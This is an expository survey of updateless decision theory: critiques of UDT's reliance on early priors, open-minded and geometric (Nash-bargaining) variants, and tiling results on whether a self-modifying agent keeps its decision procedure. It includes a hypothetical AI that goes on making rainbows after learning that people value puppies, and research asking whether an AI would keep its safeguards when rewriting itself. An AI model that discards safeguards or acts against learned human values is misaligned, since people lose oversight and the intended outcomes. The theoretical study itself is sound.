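Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) argues that an updateless agent can keep its early mistakes forever. Wyeth expects ordinary Bayesian agents with reasonable but different priors to come to agree as they see more evidence. An updateless agent also responds to evidence, as the urn example showed, but it always chooses its responses using its original prior.

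The damage therefore depends on how early that prior is. The strictest form of updatelessness goes back to before the agent existed, because someone may have studied its code when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then have to choose its commitments knowing only what pure reason could establish about the universe. Starting once the agent knows some basic facts is safer, but then it could apparently just make its commitments at that point. Wyeth answers that no real agent can think of every useful commitment at once. UDT lets it honour a commitment that it only later realises it should have made.

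He thinks it is much riskier to fix the agent's mathematical beliefs as well, because one early mistake about mathematics might then commit the agent to a bad strategy forever. He also doesn't accept the defence that all mathematical structures are real. He sees no direct reason to believe it, and he expects agents that care about other universes to lose out to those that care only about this one.

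His alternative is an EDT agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future. It would take one box in any Newcomb-like problem it had anticipated. But if it could make binding commitments from the moment of its creation, it might make them while almost completely ignorant, as a UDT agent does. It would at least be able to use any mathematics it had worked out before making each one.

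### Letting the prior change

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes a family of theories that allow some changes to the prior without fully updating on the evidence. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a third author proposed the idea in 2023. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them explained that they meant to revise the prior when the agent becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked and when it rethinks how one should set priors.

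Demski's 2024 essay, also titled *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, begins with a mugging in which the Predictor asks for $100 every week, always citing the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the Predictor would have given the agent $10,000 every week. If utility is linear in money, the calculation that justified the first payment also justifies every later one, so UDT pays forever. Demski expects many readers to lose their enthusiasm for this by the hundredth week, and sooner if the Predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

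He also argues that UDT assumes its prior matches the problem. An agent that has to discover what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which will include some very strange worlds. Demski imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward refusal, as the second Predictor did earlier. If the agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1%, it will refuse to pay in the usual mugging on Earth if the lizards' reward exceeds about $490,000, even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth.

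To avoid this, Demski considers two conditions. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₘ be what P₀ would become after updating on everything the agent observed up to time m.

- Under *Learning-UDT*, for every m there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₘ. The original prior P₀ is included, so the agent's later choices must be best both by its first beliefs and by each of its later ones.
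- Under *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time t follows UDT with the prior P at time g(t), where g increases without limit. It eventually takes every observation into account, but it may do so after a long delay.

For example, let g(t) be t/10, rounded down, and suppose the agent sees how the coin landed in week 1. It pays a total of $900 over nine weeks and stops in week 10. If the Predictor tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because its delayed prior would never include the latest toss. The delay has much the same role as f in policy selection, and nothing determines how long it should be. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can fail to learn the facts it needs to recognise a counterfactual mugging. He doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

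Demski imagines a critic who objects that UDT passes up the best action in its actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that a learning agent would eventually ignore that reason. He replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior itself is good. He asks the critic to suppose that people have a perfect description of human values and want to build an AI that uses UDT, but have narrowed the right prior to only two candidates. The AI could find out which is correct, and choosing by an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic. The critic agrees that the AI should update on this question. Demski concludes that people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

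### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a formula. His example is an AI whose designers don't know whether human values favour puppies or rainbows and think the two equally likely. Filling a universe with the right thing is worth 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows, and the AI will soon learn which is right. Demski also considers "nosy" hypotheses, which care just as much about what the AI would have done in the other universe. A hypothesis can be nosy without the other universe being real, for instance if it values patterns in a simulation or a mathematical description of that universe. The expected values are:

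| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever is right | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever is wrong | 0 | 95 |

UDT learns what people value and acts on it when its hypotheses are ordinary, but when they are nosy, it makes rainbows even after learning that people value only puppies.

*Geometric UDT* treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent follows a fallback policy π_b, which is whatever an ordinary updating agent would do. The gain that a policy π offers to hypothesis Hᵢ is:

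Gᵢ(π) = E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)

The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of these gains, G₁(π) × G₂(π) × ..., a rule that economists call the Nash bargaining solution. A variant raises each gain to the power P(Hᵢ), the probability of its hypothesis, which makes the result depend less on how the prior is divided into hypotheses.

In the nosy example, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would give them 200 and 0, for gains of 100 and −90 and a product of −9,000. Staying with the fallback gives a product of 0, and no division of the two universes does better.

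Now suppose each hypothesis could get 100 from its own universe but 150 from the other, because puppies are easier to make in the rainbow universe and rainbows in the puppy universe. If the AI makes each where it is easier, both hypotheses get 150 instead of 100. The product of their gains is 50 × 50 = 2,500, which makes this the best deal available. The AI therefore keeps some of the benefits of updatelessness without sacrificing any hypothesis entirely to the others. Its policy still maximises expected utility according to some prior, with weights set by the bargaining.

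A reader pointed out that the formula can go wrong when it multiplies two losses, because the product is positive. In the last example, an AI that made neither puppies nor rainbows would produce a loss of 100 under each hypothesis, and the product would be 10,000. The designer would have to rule out any policy that does worse than the fallback under even one hypothesis, and Demski's description of the bargain seems to assume this restriction.

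Another reader thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in the nosy example. If people care equally about both universes whichever values they turn out to have, they have no reason to give anything up to find out which values those are. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds described a real mixture of preferences. But if the odds describe uncertainty about what people truly value, he prefers a policy that does reasonably well by whichever values are the true ones. A third reader proposed changing the AI's goal so that it cares only about matching its output to what it learns, which would avoid nosy hypotheses without bargaining.

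The method also breaks down when two hypotheses value outcomes in exactly opposite ways. Any policy that is better than the fallback under one is worse under the other, so the agent can avoid a loss under either only if there is no gain under both. The product is then zero, however much a policy would gain under the other hypotheses, and the agent has no reason to prefer that policy to the fallback. Demski confirmed that one such pair is enough to cause this. He expects machine learning to produce sets of hypotheses in which every member has an opposite, so that no policy could improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. The agent might then have to bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but he doesn't say how to choose one.

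## Whether such an agent would keep its own decision procedure

A program that can edit its own code has to decide which program will make its later choices. To compare the candidates, it must predict what each would output, including its present self. One decision-maker trusts another, as Demski and colleagues define it, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them doesn't want its later versions to lose them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues mainly ask whether an AI system would keep its safeguards. They also use tiling as a test of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent.

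### What a CDT agent would change

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday. On Tuesday a Predictor with 99% accuracy scans it and fills the boxes for Newcomb's problem, and on Wednesday the agent chooses. The rewrite affects what the scan finds, so CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer, which raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. CDT recommends making a binding commitment before the forecast for the same reason. But if the Predictor scanned the agent on Sunday, nothing the agent does on Monday can affect the forecast, even if the Predictor waits until Tuesday to work it out from the scan. Becoming a one-boxer would then lose the agent $1,000. The agent's ideal successor, often called "Son of CDT", takes one box if the rewrite influenced the forecast and both boxes if it didn't.

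An EDT agent would write a different successor than a CDT agent would. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers a counterfactual mugging in which the Predictor makes its forecast before the agent rewrites itself and asks for money afterward. The CDT agent's successor, Son of CDT, refuses to pay, but Son of EDT may pay because the decision to rewrite was evidence about the forecast.

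Causal decision theorists can give their usual reply, that a disposition may be worth acquiring even if acting on it is a mistake. Some also hold that UDT evaluates policies while CDT and EDT evaluate acts, so the theories are answers to different questions. Demski rejects this view in his February 2026 essay *Coherent Care*. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't put those decisions in conflict.

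### Successors that must be proved safe

Suppose a program accepts a successor only if PA proves that the successor is safe. The program is itself safe if every successor it accepts is safe. To prove this in PA, it would need the following sentence for every possible successor Y:

□(Y is safe) → Y is safe

Suppose a program accepts successors that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves safe. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves this successor safe, then it is safe" only for successors it already proves safe. The program can therefore check particular successors, but it can't justify its general rule, so it can't rely on that rule to accept a copy of itself. *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) starts with such a program, which fails to prove itself safe, and adjusts it so that it can trust itself.

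An agent that strengthens PA by assuming that PA is sound can approve a successor that reasons in PA, but not one that makes the same added assumption. If each agent must use a weaker theory than its parent, an agent can plan for a fixed number of generations but not for an unlimited series. According to *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, researchers know a fair amount about proof-based tiling when the chain of successors is finite, and much less about tiling with probabilities.

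An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need to prove that its successor's conclusions are true. If it can get 5 by acting now, and thinks a successor would get 10 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, leaving the choice to the successor is worth 9.9. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that such agents avoid the Löbian obstacle, but he didn't prove a tiling result for them. Demski, discussing *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for help with this research, says he has lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Probabilities don't remove every difficulty. The Troll Bridge agent gave probability 1 to whatever PA proved, and Löb's theorem still led it to the wrong conclusion.

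A useful result must also allow for a successor whose actions its parent can't predict. If the parent could work out everything the successor would do, it could easily trust the successor, but it would have little reason to build a more capable one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean Principle. Reflective oracles don't satisfy it, because they let an agent look up its successor's output in advance.

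### When UDT has no reason to rewrite itself

In the model Demski and colleagues use, an agent's observation includes its memories, and some of its actions are self-modifications, which fix how it will respond to certain other observations. Each self-modification has a counterpart action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to rewire itself with a soldering iron. Any self-modifying policy therefore has an equivalent without self-modification, in which the agent pretends to modify itself and then behaves as the modified agent would have.

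The model assumes that a policy and its plain equivalent have the same expected utility. Without a fairness assumption like this, the environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves.

UDT 1.1 then never strictly prefers to modify itself. It compares whole policies, and for every policy that involves self-modification, it also considers one that does just as well without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to rely on a later decision.

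UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, and it sometimes has a good reason to rewrite itself. In one example, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and is told to choose a second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it believes that it will press red the second time with probability 0.8, whatever it does now. Its options are worth:

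green: 0.2 × 10 = 2

red: 0.8 × 5 = 4

green, and rewire itself to press green next time: 10

To prove that UDT 1.0 won't rewrite itself, one has to exclude cases like this. Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. They call this "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good. Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

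- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modification changes the response to only one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying yourself to do b later is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify yourself and doing b later anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: supposing only that its later action will be the one from the best pair of actions, the agent expects to do at least as well as that pair would.
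- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the later action in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions that produces.

Let V(a) be the expected utility, according to the prior, of doing a now, and V(a, b) that of doing a now and b later. Let m be a self-modification that makes the agent do b* later, and m′ the corresponding pretence. "Max" means the highest value over all actions a that aren't self-modifications, and over all later actions b where b appears. The proof shows that no line in this table is higher than the one below it:

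| Value | Why it is no higher than the next line |
|---|---|
| V(m) | It equals the next line by Fine-Grained Fairness |
| V(m′, b*) | m′ is one of the ordinary actions |
| max V(a, b*) | b* is one of the possible later actions |
| max V(a, b) | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| max V(a, the later action in the best pair) | It equals the next line by Action Coordination |
| max V(a, whatever UDT 1.0 chooses later) | It equals the next line because the agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 |
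| max V(a) | |

So the agent never values modifying itself more than the best ordinary action. In the button game, pressing green both times is best, but red may look best when the agent considers the second press by itself. Action Coordination then fails, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They expect to relax the limit on self-modification, but not to remove it for agents that learn, because such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

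### Does FDT endorse itself?

In June 2025 a contributor to LessWrong argued that FDT has a flaw like UDT 1.0's and that an FDT agent would sometimes want to replace it. FDT agents cooperate in the *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, as in the earlier game between identical agents, because one output determines both acts. The 2025 argument makes the game asymmetric. Someone copies an agent, randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. The guard's payoffs are 1 higher than the inmate's. Adding 1 to one player's payoffs in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma gives a game of this kind:

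| | Inmate cooperates | Inmate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Guard cooperates | Guard 3, inmate 2 | Guard 1, inmate 3 |
| Guard defects | Guard 4, inmate 0 | Guard 2, inmate 1 |

The copies have different observations, so the graph has one node for FDT's output on "guard" and another for its output on "inmate". Neither depends on the other, since a program can consistently treat the two roles differently. If the inmate cooperates with probability p, the guard expects 1 + 2p from cooperating and 2 + 2p from defecting. The guard therefore defects, and so does the inmate by similar reasoning. They average 1.5, while agents that cooperate in both roles average 2.5. Drawing arrows to both nodes from a shared computation doesn't help, because setting a node deletes the arrows into it.

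But this calculation considers only the guard's payoff, so the agent has already updated on its role. Before updating, it is equally likely to be either player, and its output on "guard" also determines what its copy does when the copy is the guard. Averaged over both roles, setting that output to "cooperate" is worth 2 + 0.5p and setting it to "defect" is worth 1.5 + 0.5p, so an FDT agent that evaluated its options this way would cooperate. The argument was supposed to work even if FDT is updateless in this sense, so the example doesn't establish the argument's conclusion. The button game is a better example, because an agent that sets one output at a time can go wrong there even without updating.

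A reader replied by quoting a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of FDT where agents compare policies instead of single actions. In the graph, this could mean adding a node for the whole policy, with arrows to each output, and setting that node. The critic agreed that this seems to solve the problem but was disappointed that the paper's main formula leaves it out.

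### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

The most demanding assumption in the UDT 1.0 theorem is Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent's prior gives the later action A a value of 6 and B a value of 5, but the agent hasn't finished comparing them and thinks each is equally likely to come out higher. It may then expect 5.5 from choosing whichever it finds better. Rewiring itself to do A looks 0.5 better than leaving the choice to its later self, even though that later self would choose A. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean Principle.

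They hope to replace it with a theorem for agents that use logical inductors. The first difficulty is that a UDT agent's policy would have to cover every belief state the agent might reach, but a full description of tomorrow's beliefs is too long for today's inductor to have assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for assigning probabilities to such sentences, so that each day's change in belief becomes a Bayesian update on the new probabilities. His rules still permit an inductor that assigns probability 1 to its probabilities never changing.

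The inductor's early beliefs may also be very poor. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use later calculations the way UDT 1.1 uses evidence in a variant of counterfactual mugging. In this variant, the Predictor asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails, using a coin of unknown bias. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If the Predictor forecasts what the agent would do after seeing the same tosses, UDT 1.1 takes them into account and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the Predictor's reward instead depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the tosses it might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays regardless of which tosses it saw. Nobody yet knows how to give an agent mathematical beliefs that work this way.

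*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 note, describes the original theorem as requiring a coherent prior and logical omniscience, and claims to remove the need for omniscience. No review or reply seems to have appeared, so its theorems remain the author's own claims.

The note allows Faith in Joint Argmax to fail by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the example with A and B, ε is 0.5. The note also considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and tests hypotheses that each recommend a pair of actions and promise a payoff. Under the note's conditions, the average error tends to zero.

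That is a weaker guarantee than the original. Suppose the agent prefers a self-modification by 1, but only on rounds whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Its average preference over the first 10,000 rounds is only 0.01, and the average approaches zero as the rounds continue. But there are infinitely many such rounds, and a single one could be enough for the agent to rewrite itself.

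The basic version of the result also requires that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. The note shows why with two actions whose payoffs depend on the agent's response elsewhere:

| | First response elsewhere | Second response elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Action 1 is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent gives the second response whenever it takes action 1, and the first whenever it takes action 2, then action 1 is worth 0.2 and action 2 is worth 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same pattern. The condition therefore excludes some of the correlations that UDT was meant to handle.

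The note offers two ways to avoid this condition. The agent can limit itself to cases where the action it actually takes is best for every response elsewhere, but this may exclude the best policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, while exploring less and less often. An agent that decides only once cannot do this. This method also requires each pair to have a constant average payoff, and the average is not constant if a Predictor bases its rewards on what the agent usually does.

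Even if these theorems are correct, they cover only a successor that uses the same inductor as its parent. The note leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, and suggests that some form of communication might help. Scott Garrabrant had proposed communication between instances of UDT as a way to improve Demski's theorems, but Demski reports in online notes (abramdemski 2025) that his first proof sketch for this idea was incorrect. *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research mentoring programme MATS, says he is now working with two inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and wants to know when one should trust the other. In *Coherent Care*, he was still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem.
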